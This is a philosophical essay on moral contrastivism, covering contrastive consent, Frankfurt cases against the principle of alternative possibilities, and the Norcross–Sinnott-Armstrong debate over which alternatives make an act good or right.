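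Graham (2023), in *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*, argues that you don't need contrastive consent. He says people do not talk this way, and a bystander who shouts "if you're going to harm me, hurl me!" is giving you an order rather than permission. He thinks you may hurl her even if she says nothing and has no preference. At most, she must not prefer being killed, and even that preference doesn't always rule out hurling her. If hurling her would only break her arm, you should do it even if she would rather have the trolley kill her.

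Graham also argues against the assumption that harming people as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. Suppose you can press one of two buttons, each of which is certain to save the five. The first has a minute chance of saving them by turning the trolley onto Ann and killing her. The second has the same minute chance of saving them by hurling Ben at the trolley and paralysing him. Graham thinks it obvious that you should press the second. But if paralysing Ben as a means were a greater wrong than killing Ann as a side effect, an equal chance of it would also be worse, and you should press the first.

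The argument assumes that the wrongness of taking a risk is proportional to the wrongness of the harm. Pummer could reply that a rule against using people applies with full force only to someone who knowingly uses them, and that pressing a button with a one in a million chance of hurling Ben is not much like throwing him yourself. As for the point about silence, he thinks that if the bystander is unconscious, it is enough that she would have agreed to the lesser harm.

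The remaining bystander doesn't care which you do. If she has merely failed to form a preference, Graham seems right, since it is hard to believe that her indifference would allow you to kill her but not to paralyse her. If she also says that nobody may use her body to stop a trolley, Pummer's view is easier to accept, because we usually let people refuse to have their bodies used even when refusing is bad for them. Graham would still let you hurl her. But he agrees that preferences, at least, are always for one thing rather than another, so on both views you may need to know more than whether she accepts being harmed.

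## Judging agents who could not have done otherwise

The driver with a gunman in his car could choose between two streets, and could even have refused to drive. Other agents have no alternative at all, and many philosophers think they cannot be to blame. These philosophers accept the principle of alternative possibilities, on which people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) reports that both sides in the debate about determinism usually took the principle for granted until Harry Frankfurt attacked it about fifty years ago.

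Contrastivists seem to need the principle more than anyone, because when an agent has only one option, they seem to have nothing to compare it with.

### Black and Jones

In Frankfurt's 1969 example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, when he can reliably tell what Jones will decide. If Jones is going to decide on something else, Black will make him decide on the act and perform it. Jones decides on the act for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, even though Jones could not have done otherwise.

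Capes and Swenson (2016), in *Frankfurt cases*, discuss a version in which Jones is a trained assassin. Black has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones does not decide on his own at noon to kill Smith, the device will make him decide then to do so. Jones decides on his own, so the device never activates.

This version avoids a well-known objection. Frankfurt's Black seems to rely on some earlier sign of what Jones will decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, something determined it, and incompatibilists will deny that Jones is responsible. Otherwise, Jones could still have decided to spare Smith. Alfred Mele and David Robb designed a case in 1998 that needs no sign, and Capes and Swenson's device works the same way. Some critics suspect that if Jones's brain allows only one decision, it determines that decision. But if the case is coherent, it separates causing an action from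 ruling out the alternatives, which usually go together. A kleptomaniac's compulsion makes her steal and prevents her from doing anything else, whereas Black's device removes Jones's alternatives without affecting what he does.

### Responsible rather than what?

Philosophers who write about these cases don't usually ask what Jones is responsible for doing *rather than what*. Their arguments nonetheless suggest four answers that a contrastivist could consider. Jones may be responsible for deciding to kill Smith:

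1. rather than not deciding to kill him;
2. rather than deciding to kill him because the device made him;
3. rather than deciding to kill him at some other moment;
4. without any comparison.

Smith's family would give the first answer, since they complain that Jones should have spared Smith. But Jones could not have done that. If Al's sister can't blame him for drinking whisky rather than lemonade when he couldn't choose lemonade, it seems the family can't blame Jones either. David Widerker has defended the principle of alternative possibilities by arguing that someone in Jones's position could ask, "What should I have done instead?" Anyone who thinks blame requires a good answer to this question has to find something else Jones could have done.

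### Deciding on his own rather than under Black's control

Jones could have avoided deciding *on his own* to kill Smith. If he had not done so at noon, the device would have made him decide to kill Smith. Capes and Swenson, who develop an idea of van Inwagen's, therefore hold that Jones is to blame for deciding on his own to kill Smith, but not for deciding to kill him.

John Martin Fischer calls leftover alternatives like this one "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to make anyone responsible. An alternative must help to explain why the agent is responsible, and Fischer thinks it can do so only if the agent would have acted freely in it, or at least freely refrained from something. Jones would not have done either if Black's device had made the decision.

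Capes and Swenson reply that people can freely avoid a decision without first choosing to avoid it. Marla is wondering whether to go to a party. She has not yet decided to go, to stay at home, or to put off deciding. If nothing is interfering with her, she is freely not deciding to go. Similarly, if Jones had not decided on his own at noon, Black would not have caused that omission, because Black's device only responds to it.

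This is a good answer to Fischer's point about freedom, but the comparison has another weakness. Nobody complains that Jones should have let a device control him. If he had, Smith would have been in just as much danger. There would have been one fewer willing assassin, which is worth something, but Smith's family aren't angry about that. Jones also didn't know that Black's control was the alternative, so his decision doesn't show that he preferred it to being controlled.

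Capes and Swenson think that Jones may still deserve as much blame as he would have without Black. They borrow an example in which a man sees a mugging and can't be bothered to call the police, not knowing that his phone is broken. He isn't to blame for failing to reach the police, but he is to blame for not trying, and the broken phone doesn't reduce the blame he deserves. A contrastivist can say that he is responsible for not trying rather than trying, but not for failing to reach the police rather than reaching them.

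Capes and Swenson also compare Jones with a man who ignores a drowning child he believes he could easily save. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have stopped him. He doesn't seem to be to blame for failing to save the child, although the sharks did nothing. Capes and Swenson ask why, if the sharks can limit what he is responsible for, a device that never intervenes can't do the same for Jones.

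Fischer once suggested that acts and omissions involve different kinds of control. Jones guides his own decision even though he has no alternative, but someone who fails to act has nothing to guide, so control over an omission must consist in being able to do the omitted act. Fischer later gave up this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lazy lifeguard who never even thinks of saving a swimmer. If he had thought of it, overwhelming fear would have kept him from trying. He seems blameworthy for not trying, although he couldn't have tried. The comparison with omissions doesn't clearly favour Capes and Swenson, because some omissions resemble the sharks case and others resemble Frankfurt's.

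*Moral Responsibility, Alternative Possibilities, and Acting on One's Own* argues that, on existing definitions of "on one's own", an agent can lack even the alternative of not deciding on their own. Whether the argument succeeds depends on which definition is right.

### Deciding now rather than at another moment

In another case, from Derk Pereboom, Joe is thinking about claiming an illegal tax deduction. He will change his mind only if a strong moral reason occurs to him, and even then he may not. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make him decide to evade tax if such a reason occurs to him. None does, and he decides on his own to evade tax. Hunt and Shabo call cases like this "buffered", because the agent must take an intermediate step before he can do otherwise.

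A defender of the principle can say that Joe had the alternative of deciding later. Suppose he decided at noon. If he had been thinking about his moral reasons just before noon, the device might have made him decide a minute later. So perhaps he is responsible for deciding at noon rather than a minute later.

Al's daughter had a reason to care whether he drank at eight or at nine, but the tax office has no reason to care exactly when Joe decides. The minute matters because he could have spent it thinking about whether evading tax was wrong. If that was up to him, we can blame him for ignoring the moral reasons rather than considering them, which is a real failing but a different one from evading tax.

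Sometimes the relevant comparison concerns a much earlier choice. When ordered to recant, Martin Luther supposedly said, "Here I stand. I can do no other." Defenders of the principle usually allow that he was responsible if his character came partly from earlier acts that he could have avoided. Likewise, a man who can't help hitting someone when he is drunk may be to blame because he could have stayed sober. This explanation doesn't cover Jones, because we can stipulate that any blame he bears for his decision doesn't come from an earlier choice.

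Luther's case also suggests that praise and blame may have different requirements. In *Alternatives and responsibility*, Moya (2014) argues that blame requires alternatives but praise does not. Mayr (2019) defends a restricted version of this asymmetry in *Alternative possibilities and asymmetry*. Widerker's question fits the asymmetry, since nobody who has acted well needs to ask what they should have done instead.

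### Alternatives that are morally better or worse

The leftover alternatives are the wrong sort. Michael McKenna has made a similar complaint about the principle itself. Suppose that Kurt steals a colleague's lunch, and that the only other thing he could have done was to sit down and whistle, which never crossed his mind. Having that alternative hardly explains why he is responsible for the theft. McKenna formulates a stricter principle, which requires the agent to have had a less bad alternative that was under his control and that he could reasonably have considered. Jones's alternative fails the last requirement, because he knew nothing about Black. So the stricter principle implies that Jones is not responsible, and anyone who is sure that he is must reject it. McKenna himself thinks that a Frankfurt case refutes it.

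Garry Young (2016), in *The principle of alternate possibilities as sufficient but not necessary*, argues that having an alternative is enough for responsibility, but that people can be responsible without one. He originally required at least one alternative to be praiseworthy or merely not immoral. Coren objected that this makes people responsible for too much. Someone who brushes his teeth for a minute and 27 seconds could have brushed them for a second less, which is not immoral, but we don't hold him morally responsible for the extra second.

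Coren's amendment makes the requirement comparative. People are responsible for an act, and deserve praise or blame for it, if they could have done something clearly morally better or clearly morally worse. In *A Response to Coren's Objections to the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, Young (2017) accepts that the original requirement needs changing, but would instead require at least one option to be the "moral inverse" of the others, so that one is moral and another immoral.

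The two versions have different implications when every option is bad. Suppose a parent must choose which of two children will die, and both will die if the parent refuses. Young thinks picking either child is immoral, because nothing morally relevant distinguishes the children, and that refusing is worse. Since no option is moral, he concludes that the parent is not responsible. But saving one child seems clearly better than saving neither, so on a natural reading of Coren's version the parent is responsible. Young avoids this result by taking "clearly" to mean a difference in kind and not just in degree.

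On its natural reading, Coren's version is more useful to a contrastivist because it requires only a ranking of the options, while Young's requires a distinction between moral and immoral ones. A contrastivist can say that the parent is responsible for saving one child rather than neither, and treat the choice between the children as a separate question.

Young discusses someone who could have stolen from a charity or donated to it, but did neither. He sees no inconsistency in praising this person for not stealing and criticising him for not donating. These look like two contrastive verdicts on the same conduct, although Young doesn't present them as such.

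Young can still hold Jones responsible, since on his view having an alternative is only a sufficient condition. For agents without a suitable alternative, he proposes the Twin World Condition, which depends on what they would have done if they had had one. Suppose a driver must take one of three roads and will hit a pedestrian on any of them. If she would still have hit a pedestrian had there been a fourth, empty road, she is responsible for hitting one in the actual case. By this test Jones is responsible too, assuming that without the device he would still have decided to kill Smith.

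The test's use of an alternative that the agent never had is promising, but it gives the wrong answer if the device intervenes. What an agent would have done doesn't show why he did what he did. Suppose Jones hesitates at noon and the device makes him decide to kill Smith, but without it he would have decided the same thing a second later. The twin Jones also decides to kill Smith, so the test seems to make the actual Jones responsible for a decision that Black forced on him.

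### Using an alternative only for comparison

Perhaps, then, Smith's family were right to compare Jones's decision with sparing Smith. The members of a contrast class must exclude one another, but the basic idea of contrastivism doesn't require that the agent could have done each of them. Two plus two equals four rather than five, even though it could not have equalled five. Freedom does require that the agent could have done either, because nobody is free to do A rather than B if they can't do B. A contrastivist can therefore say that Jones was not free to decide to kill Smith rather than spare him, but is responsible for deciding to do so.

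This means that someone can be responsible for doing A rather than B without having been free to do B. Contrastivists who deny this can only compare what the agent did with being controlled or with deciding at another moment, and neither comparison captures what the family is complaining about. So Frankfurt's cases count against limiting the contrast class to available alternatives, not against contrastivism itself.

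Jones's own beliefs provide some support for using the unavailable alternative. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, an agent is to blame for an outcome only if he made it more likely than the alternative would have. Suppose Jones is certain that Smith will die if he decides to kill him and live if he doesn't. Using Jones's probabilities, the increase, δ, is 1 − 0 = 1, so he is fully blameworthy if he would have given up nothing by sparing Smith. If we use the probabilities of someone who knows about Black and is certain he would succeed, δ is 1 − 1 = 0 and Jones is not to blame. Most people's judgement of Jones fits the first calculation, which treats sparing Smith as an option because Jones had no reason to doubt that it was one.

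His beliefs can't fully account for his responsibility, because he might have had the same beliefs if the device had forced him. But the explanation of his decision would have been different. Suppose he decided to kill Smith for a fee and had no motive to spare him. The fee then meets Lipton's condition for explaining why he decided to kill Smith rather than spare him. If the device had fired, the device would have explained his decision instead.

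Contrastivists who rely on Schaffer's account of causation have more difficulty here. By his rough test, Jones's deciding on his own rather than not doing so caused Smith to die rather than live only if Smith would have lived had Jones not decided on his own. But Black made sure that Smith would die either way. The case of the two careless hunters raised the same problem.

Kaiserman argues in *Alternative possibilities in context* that we can't save the principle by ignoring Black. Ignoring him would seem to solve both problems, because "could have done otherwise" depends on which facts we hold fixed, and Jones could have spared Smith if we don't hold Black's presence fixed. But in one story, Ann's kleptomania makes her steal Cecilia's bag. In another, she steals it for her own reasons, and her kleptomania would have made her steal it only if she had decided not to. She seems responsible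 only in the second story. To get this result from the principle, we have to hold her kleptomania fixed when it causes the theft and ignore it when it doesn't. Kaiserman concludes that her responsibility depends on what caused her act, and that what she could have done instead matters only as a guide to those causes.

A contrastivist who chose a different contrast class for each version would face the same objection. But the same class works for both, since in each we can ask why Ann stole the bag rather than leaving it. The answer is her own reasons in one version and her compulsion in the other. The drawback is that the contrast class then doesn't explain why she is excused in only one of them. Even if every claim about responsibility needs a comparison, the comparison may not be what makes anyone responsible. Stoody (2015), in *Defending Frankfurt*, similarly distinguishes the claim that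 responsible agents could have done otherwise from the claim that they are responsible partly *because* they could have.

Someone who rejects contrastivism can say this is a good reason to leave the comparison out. On this view, Jones is responsible for deciding to kill Smith because he decided to do it for his own reasons. That seems adequate for Frankfurt's case, but less so if Jones had some room to choose. Suppose Black would have made him kill Smith but didn't care how, and Jones uses a slow, painful poison rather than a quick one because he enjoys cruelty. We can blame Jones both for killing Smith rather than sparing him and for using the slow poison rather than the quick one, but he could have avoided only the second.

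## Choosing the comparison when a claim leaves it unstated

People who hear about Jones will usually say that he is to blame without specifying whether they are comparing what he did with sparing Smith or with using the quick poison. Most everyday moral claims leave out the comparison. If contrastivism is right, nobody can tell whether such a claim is true without first working out which comparison to supply, and there may be no good way to do that.

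### Nine people out of ten

A case from Norcross's book *Morality by Degrees* (2020) shows why choosing the comparison is hard. A rescuer saves nine people from a burning building when she could have saved ten. She has to bring people out one at a time, each trip is dangerous and unpleasant, and she is exhausted and burned when she stops. It seems wrong to deny that her rescue was good, since nine people are alive because of it. But if we think about the tenth person, it also seems wrong to say only that it was good.

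According to a popular test, an act is good if the world would have been worse without it. Norcross objects that the result depends on what the agent would have done instead. Suppose a rescuer saves nine people. If she would otherwise have gone home, her act passes the test. If she would otherwise have made one more trip and saved more than nine, the world would have been better without her act, so it fails.

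In his 2025 discussion of Norcross, Sinnott-Armstrong rejects the idea that there were two acts, a good act of saving nine people and a bad act of saving only nine. The rescuer's decision to stop came after the rescue, so we can assess it separately. But saving nine and saving only nine happened at the same time and place and involved the same nine people. If each person owes her $1,000 every time she rescues him, each of the nine owes her $1,000, not $2,000. Philosophers who follow Elizabeth Anscombe or Donald Davidson would agree that this is one act with two descriptions. Alvin Goldman and Jaegwon Kim divide acts more finely, and a defender of their view can point out that she could have saved at least nine without saving only nine, by saving ten.

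The argument about the reward is not decisive, because Goldman could say that people owe the money for being rescued, however many acts the rescue involved. But the puzzle remains whoever is right, because even if we divide acts as finely as possible, rescuing exactly nine people is a single act, and we still need to know whether it was good.

Contrastivists can say that it was good to save nine rather than eight, and not good to save nine rather than ten. This solves the puzzle when the speaker states a comparison. There are at least four views about which comparison applies when the speaker doesn't state one.

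| View | What supplies the missing comparison | Was it good to save nine? |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed contrast class | A moral theory, which might always use everything the agent could have done | No, if a good act has to be the best one |
| Contextualism | The setting of the conversation | "Yes" can be true in one conversation and "no" in another |
| Question under discussion | The question the speakers are trying to answer | It depends on the question |
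| Relevance scepticism | Nothing that anyone has been able to identify | Suspend judgement |

### The four views

Maximising consequentialism is an example of the first view. It holds that an act is right only if no available alternative would have had better results, so it always compares the act with everything the agent could have done. It therefore implies that the rescuer acted wrongly. Kagan (2025), in *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, points out that maximisers can still rank wrong acts, and so can say that saving only one person would have been much worse. Satisficing consequentialists require only that an act do enough good, which nine rescues may well do. Norcross thinks any fixed standard of this sort is arbitrary. Kagan replies that the right answer need not be arbitrary just because philosophers disagree about which acts are mistakes.

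With a fixed class of options, the verdict doesn't depend on who is talking. But a single verdict about all the options can obscure what we most want to know about responsibility. The driver with a gunman in his car has an excuse for not refusing to drive, but no excuse for not taking the empty street. If we ask whether he is responsible for the pedestrian's injury relative to all his options at once, we have to leave out one of these facts or return to comparing the options in pairs.

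Norcross is a contextualist. He defines "good" and "right", as he does "harm", by comparison with "the appropriate alternative":

- An act is good if and only if it is better than the appropriate alternative.
- An act is right if and only if it is at least as good as the appropriate alternative.

The definitions leave out the conversation, which helps to determine which alternative is appropriate. Sinnott-Armstrong therefore rewrites them as claims about sentences. If someone says "the act was good", what she says is true if and only if the act was better than the alternative that is appropriate in her conversation. Norcross accepts this version and treats "good" rather like "tall", which can apply to a child among her classmates but not among adults. He thinks that in most conversations the appropriate alternative for the rescuer is to save nobody, or perhaps one person, so even saving three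 would count as good.

The third view is an attempt to explain in more detail how conversations do this. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, many linguists already think speakers keep track of a question under discussion, because this helps explain features of speech such as stress. "He took the *crowded* street" answers a question about which street he took, while "*he* took the crowded street" answers a question about who took it. Contrastivists can use the same question to find the contrast class. If detectives are asking how the gunman escaped, the contrast in "the driver is responsible" is probably between driving and refusing. If the pedestrian's family are asking why the driver was in that street, the contrast is probably between the two streets.

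This gives contrastivists independent evidence that conversations supply alternatives. But it shows only which alternatives the speakers are comparing, and they may be asking the wrong question. For example, an insurer who asks only whether the driver should have refused to help the gunman won't find out about the empty street.

Relevance sceptics don't try to find the right alternatives. Sinnott-Armstrong distinguishes what a sentence means from what a speaker means by it. "The rescue was good" always means that the rescue was good compared with the relevant alternatives. A speaker may use it to convey that saving nine was better than saving eight or fewer, which is true. But the sentence itself is true only if some alternatives really are relevant, and Sinnott-Armstrong suspends judgement about that, so he neither affirms nor denies that the rescue was good.

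Sinnott-Armstrong takes the same approach to moral knowledge. In the encyclopedia's example, someone may well know that it is wrong to end a pregnancy with unsterilised rather than sterilised equipment. He would suspend judgement about whether she knows that it is wrong to end the pregnancy. Baumann notes in *Some Problems for Moral Contrastivism* that this scepticism has a stronger and a weaker form. On the stronger form, there are facts about relevance that we can't discover. On the weaker form, we suspend judgement even about whether there are such facts. The 2025 discussion favours the weaker form, since it asserts neither that some alternatives are relevant nor that none are.

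### Sinnott-Armstrong's case against contextualism

Sinnott-Armstrong argues that contextualists can't say how a conversation makes an alternative appropriate, and that without this we can't tell what their theory implies. Part of the difficulty is that the agent, speaker and audience may be in different contexts. Someone may act on Monday, a speaker may comment on the act on Tuesday, and an audience may hear a recording on Wednesday. If the agent's context determined the appropriate alternative, the verdict would be the same whoever was talking, which contextualists deny. If the audience's context determines it, a claim by a blogger whose readers have very different beliefs may have no single appropriate alternative.

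The speaker's context alone doesn't help much. She may believe both that people should save lives when they can and that we shouldn't ask too much of them, and these beliefs suggest different comparisons. She may also know less than the agent. Suppose she calls an act good because she can't think of anything better, but the agent did think of something better and rejected it out of selfishness. Sinnott-Armstrong says the act doesn't seem good in that case, even if everyone in the conversation has overlooked the better option.

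Perhaps the appropriate alternative is one that people *ought* to consider. If this is a moral "ought", the account is circular, because contextualists are trying to explain moral terms. Other norms avoid the circle but give bad results:

- What people normally consider or do is a poor guide. Most people never consider giving away half their money, and if most firefighters were lazy, few would go back for the tenth person.
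- The speaker's purposes may be bad ones, or may conflict with each other.
- An institution's rules may be corrupt. A gang may forbid its members to disobey their leader, but that doesn't make obedience good.

David Lewis held that when we are attending to a possibility, however far-fetched, it is relevant to what we know. Norcross partly follows Lewis, saying that attention often plays a role in selecting the appropriate alternative. Sinnott-Armstrong replies with the example of a defence lawyer who argues that his client did a good deed because he killed only three people when he could have killed five. The judge and jury have to pay attention to what the lawyer says, but this doesn't make killing five the appropriate alternative. A contextualist might answer that killing nobody is still among the appropriate alternatives and that a good act must be better than all of them, but almost nothing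 anyone does is good by that standard.

Norcross also thinks that earlier remarks can affect which comparison we make. In his example, Perot never gives more than $1,000 a month to charity. One month he plans to give $1,000 to fight drought in Somalia, but gives it to homeless people in Dallas instead, and twenty children die in Somalia who would otherwise have lived. We will probably compare the donation with something better if we have just been discussing his plan, and with something worse if we have been discussing the months when he gave nothing. How we describe the donation can have the same effect, since "he gave $1,000 this month" sounds better than "he switched his donation from Somalia to Dallas".

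Sinnott-Armstrong objects that Perot can't make it true that his donation was good just by first mentioning how little he usually gives, and his opponents can't make it false by bringing up Somalia. Such remarks affect only which comparison seems appropriate, while Norcross's definitions depend on which comparison actually is appropriate. If attention, norms, earlier remarks and descriptions all count, they will sometimes point to different alternatives, and contextualists have no rule for weighing them.

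These arguments are a serious challenge to Norcross, but some of them rely on judgements that Sinnott-Armstrong can't make himself. As a relevance sceptic, he can't say that killing five is irrelevant in the lawyer's case, or that the selfish agent's act wasn't good. He can say that Norcross should accept these judgements, since Norcross thinks that some alternatives are appropriate and others aren't. But the arguments don't show that scepticism deals any better with the lawyer. Sinnott-Armstrong can give the lawyer a good answer, that killing three people was better than killing five and much worse than killing nobody, but Norcross can give the same answer.

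### Norcross's reply

Norcross uses "the appropriate alternative" to mean a single option, not a set. That option sets a standard, as when someone says, "You have to save at least five." All the options can be ranked by their results, so an act that is at least as good as saving five is also at least as good as everything below it. Norcross now prefers to call the standard the appropriate "option", because the agent's own act can set it. Using a single standard helps with the lawyer, because a good act no longer has to be better than every alternative that anyone mentions, but it doesn't explain why the standard should be killing nobody rather than killing five.

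When a claim leaves the comparison unstated, Norcross relies on what people expect of each other to supply it. He imagines two people discussing a rescuer who saved seven out of ten, who agree about the facts and about how much better it would have been to save each extra person. One calls the rescue good because she thinks that saving anyone at such a risk is as much as we can reasonably expect. The other calls it bad because she expects all ten to be saved. Norcross compares them with two people who disagree about whether LeBron James is tall for a professional basketball player because they have different ideas about how tall such players have to be. A claim can be true as the speaker means it even if it is false as the hearer understands it, and nobody has to decide whose standard is correct.

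He adds that consequentialists already face disputes they can't settle, such as whether it is better to tell a dying partner the truth about an old affair or a comforting lie. The lack of a method for settling such disputes doesn't refute consequentialism.

The comparison with height leaves out how people view moral disagreement. People rarely care if their friends have a different cut-off for "tall". But if two firefighters disagree about whether to expect a colleague to go back for the tenth person, each probably thinks the other is mistaken. If "what we can reasonably expect" is a moral standard, Norcross has explained one moral term by using another, which is circular in the way Sinnott-Armstrong described. If it only means what people actually expect, the explanation isn't circular, but a group with very low expectations can make almost anything right.

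Norcross accepts something close to this. In one of his examples, two followers of Ayn Rand keep discussing *Atlas Shrugged* while some children drown. One of them says that it is "perfectly permissible" to carry on, and this may be true in their conversation, because context can change what "permissible" picks out. But context can't change how the options compare, so it is true in every conversation that saving the children would have been much better. It would also have been much better if the two of them had been inclined to call their behaviour wrong.

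Kagan finds it hard to reconcile this with Norcross's claim that consequentialists should do without the notion of rightness. If Norcross can add a contextualist account of rightness to a theory that ranks options, others can add a maximising account instead. Norcross answers that he is offering an account of the word "right". Maximisers and satisficers disagree about which single property the word picks out, whereas he thinks it picks out different properties in different conversations. On this account, the followers of Rand are less worrying, because the truth of their sentence shows only that they have set themselves a very low standard.

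Norcross and Sinnott-Armstrong end up with similar views. Both think that the fundamental moral facts are comparisons between options, and that the options' consequences determine how they compare. Norcross says he struggles to see how "good in contrast with the relevant alternatives" differs from "better than the appropriate alternative". The main difference is that Norcross thinks people often say something true when they call an act good, whereas Sinnott-Armstrong says only that what they have in mind may be true.

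They also disagree about how these words work. Norcross compares "appropriate" with words like "today", which refer to different things on different occasions. Sinnott-Armstrong objects that "today is Tuesday and today is not Tuesday" can't be true unless midnight passes while someone is saying it, whereas "the rescue was good and the rescue was not good" can express a truth if the speaker changes the comparison halfway through. This objection isn't very strong, since other words of the same kind, such as "that", can shift within a sentence, as when someone points at one coat and then another and says, "That is mine and that isn't."

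If we can ask the speaker what she meant, it makes little practical difference which philosopher is right, because both would find out which comparison she had in mind and then assess it. Their disagreement matters more when we can't ask, as when a court has to apply a statute. In the Lone Palm Hotel case, Justice Tobriner chose the lifeguard over the sign as the comparison, based on the statute's main duty. This looks like a good reason for choosing a comparison, at least when applying that statute.

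Sinnott-Armstrong's arguments count against a general rule for finding the relevant alternatives, but they are compatible with reasons like Tobriner's. Perhaps alternatives are relevant only to a particular duty or complaint. The empty street is relevant to the pedestrian's complaint that the driver put shoppers in danger, and refusing to drive is relevant to the bank's complaint that he helped the gunman escape. A sceptic could accept this by treating the complaint as another thing that a complete claim must specify.

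### Absurd comparisons

Contrastivists also face the objection that they allow comparisons nobody should make. Baumann imagines driving a truck through the Gobi desert and meeting a traveller who is dying of thirst. The truck contains 500 bottles of sparkling water, some gasoline, supposed to be harmful but not lethal in small doses, and some lethal insecticide. Offering the traveller gasoline is acceptable out of {gasoline, insecticide}, but nobody could justify offering it by leaving the water out of the comparison.

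The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example. According to contrastivists, you ought to burn down your neighbour's house while she is at work rather than while she is inside, even if you could have taken her a plate of cookies instead.

The definition of a contrast class doesn't rule these comparisons out. Hough's *A dilemma for Sinnott-Armstrong's Moderate Pyrrhonian Moral Scepticism* quotes Sinnott-Armstrong's conditions for contrast classes of beliefs, which require at least two members that can't both be true. "I should offer him gasoline" and "I should offer him insecticide" meet these conditions if he needs only one drink.

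Baumann thinks that the value of the traveller's life forces us to include the water. In non-moral cases, our practical interests usually determine which alternatives we must include. A customer in an ice cream parlour can know that he is eating vanilla ice cream without ruling out cleverly disguised fish, but a food inspector checking dubious vendors near the harbour may have to rule it out. Baumann also raises the possibility that a restriction on contrast classes is justified only relative to a contrast class of restrictions, which would need its own restrictions, and so on.

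Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Replies to Hough, Baumann and Blaauw*, discusses how contrastivists can handle these cases. The view he defends in 2025 gives a simple answer: the contrastive claims are true, and nothing terrible follows from them. It is better to offer the traveller gasoline than insecticide. That would make the offer of gasoline acceptable only if insecticide were the only relevant alternative, and a relevance sceptic never says that it is.

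But he never says that it isn't, either. Most of us don't suspend judgement about whether it is acceptable to give gasoline to a man dying of thirst when there is water in the truck. Contextualists can do better because, as the encyclopedia explains, they can say that "you ought to burn down her house while she is at work" is false in any ordinary conversation, since ordinary conversations don't restrict the alternatives to even worse crimes. They lose this advantage if they let the speaker's intentions determine the contrast class, because a speaker may intend an absurd one.

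A sceptic can still say that it is wrong to offer the traveller gasoline rather than water. That is all the traveller needs for his complaint, so the main drawback of suspending judgement is that it sounds strange.

It would be a mistake to ban absurd contrast classes to avoid the strangeness, because people sometimes have good reason to use them. A murderer's victim who would rather freeze than burn has good reason to compare the two. Likewise, if the truck driver is determined not to give away any water, it matters a great deal to the traveller whether he gets gasoline or insecticide. But it is a mistake to treat a comparison of those two as an answer to his complaint about the water.

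Choosing the right contrast class wouldn't settle another of Baumann's cases. A man driving at 20 miles an hour kills a child who suddenly runs into the road. The street, Z-street, is nearly always deserted, so it seems that he was just unlucky. But it is in a neighbourhood full of schools and kindergartens, where everyone knows that children may run into the road, so it also seems that he should have driven more carefully. In both judgments we compare driving at 20 with driving more slowly, but we estimate the risk from a different group of places, or reference class.

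Suppose a child runs out on one trip in 100,000 along Z-street, but on one trip in 500 across the whole neighbourhood. If we measure blame by how much the driver's speed raised the chance of a death, he deserves 200 times as much blame on the second figure as on the first. Baumann concludes that some judgements of blame are relative to a reference class as well as to a contrast class, and that the prosecution and the defence may choose different ones.

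If the driver knew that Z-street was usually deserted, the narrower class seems fairer, because it uses more of what he knew. But this doesn't always help. If he had driven down Z-street only twice before, he had very little evidence about that street and a lot about the neighbourhood. So even when a claim states its contrast, as in "he is to blame for driving at 20 rather than 10", we may need something more to say whether it is true.

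### What someone really ought to do

The encyclopedia also imagines an exasperated objector who knows that he ought to take the bus rather than drive his SUV, and who wants to know whether he ought to take the bus. If he means that there must be an answer that isn't relative to any alternatives, he is just denying contrastivism. But he may want an answer relative to some specially important contrast class. The encyclopedia suggests four candidates, which can overlap:

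- **Doing the act or not doing it.** For the rescuer, this is {save exactly nine, don't save exactly nine}. The second option includes both saving ten people and saving nobody, so we can't rank it without knowing which of these she would have done.
- **Everything the agent could have done.** This set includes saving ten people, so it isn't true that the rescuer ought to have saved exactly nine.
- **The finest possible division of the options.** This separates Professor Procrastinate's accepting the review and writing it from her accepting it and not writing it. But it also separates entering the building left foot first from entering it right foot first. If these are equally good, neither is the single best option.
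- **A set that makes every morally relevant distinction.** This ignores the rescuer's feet, but we have to know already which distinctions are morally relevant.

The last of these seems best for most purposes. It would be circular as a definition of "ought", but we can use it to answer the commuter if we already have some moral views. Cost, exercise and pollution may matter, and the colour of the bus presumably doesn't.

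None of these sets works for every judgement of responsibility. The set of everything Jones could have done leaves out sparing Smith, the comparison Smith's family care about. And if the rescuer must answer for all her options together, we can't distinguish criticising her for leaving one person inside from criticising her for going in at all.

Contrastivists can still reserve one contrast class for moral claims. But if that class is always everything the agent can do, their view about morality amounts to the first of the four.

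### Contextualism about "free" and "responsible"

Some philosophers have used contextualism to explain how we can truly call someone free at a trial but not in a philosophy seminar. In 2001 John Hawthorne suggested that an act is free only if it has no causal explanation beyond the agent's control, apart from those we are properly ignoring. At a trial we usually ignore what happened before the defendant was born, so we can truly say that he acted freely. We can't ignore it in a seminar on determinism, where we can truly say that nobody acts freely. *Contextualizing Free Will* notes that Hawthorne modelled this on Lewis's account of knowledge and was only trying it out.

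Willaschek (2010), in *Non-Relativist Contextualism about Free Will*, endorses three objections by Richard Feldman to Hawthorne's account. First, the account makes the verdict in the seminar compatible with the one at the trial, though most people would think they contradict each other. Second, it lets incompatibilists win every philosophical discussion without an argument, because raising determinism is enough to make it relevant. Third, it gives only a necessary condition for freedom, so it doesn't distinguish free acts from random ones.

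*Contextualizing Free Will* adds that incompatibilists won't accept Hawthorne's use of "control", since they deny that we control anything if earlier events determine it. It also criticises him for offering no evidence from ordinary speech, and gives examples meant to provide it. In one, Fred pays for a bungee jump, gets too scared, and climbs back down. The organiser says that it was his free choice not to jump, because nobody forced him. His girlfriend says that it wasn't, because he was too scared, and both speakers seem to be right.

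But these speakers don't need the context to complete their claims, because each mentions the barrier they have in mind. A contrastivist can combine the two claims by saying that Fred was free from force but not from fear.

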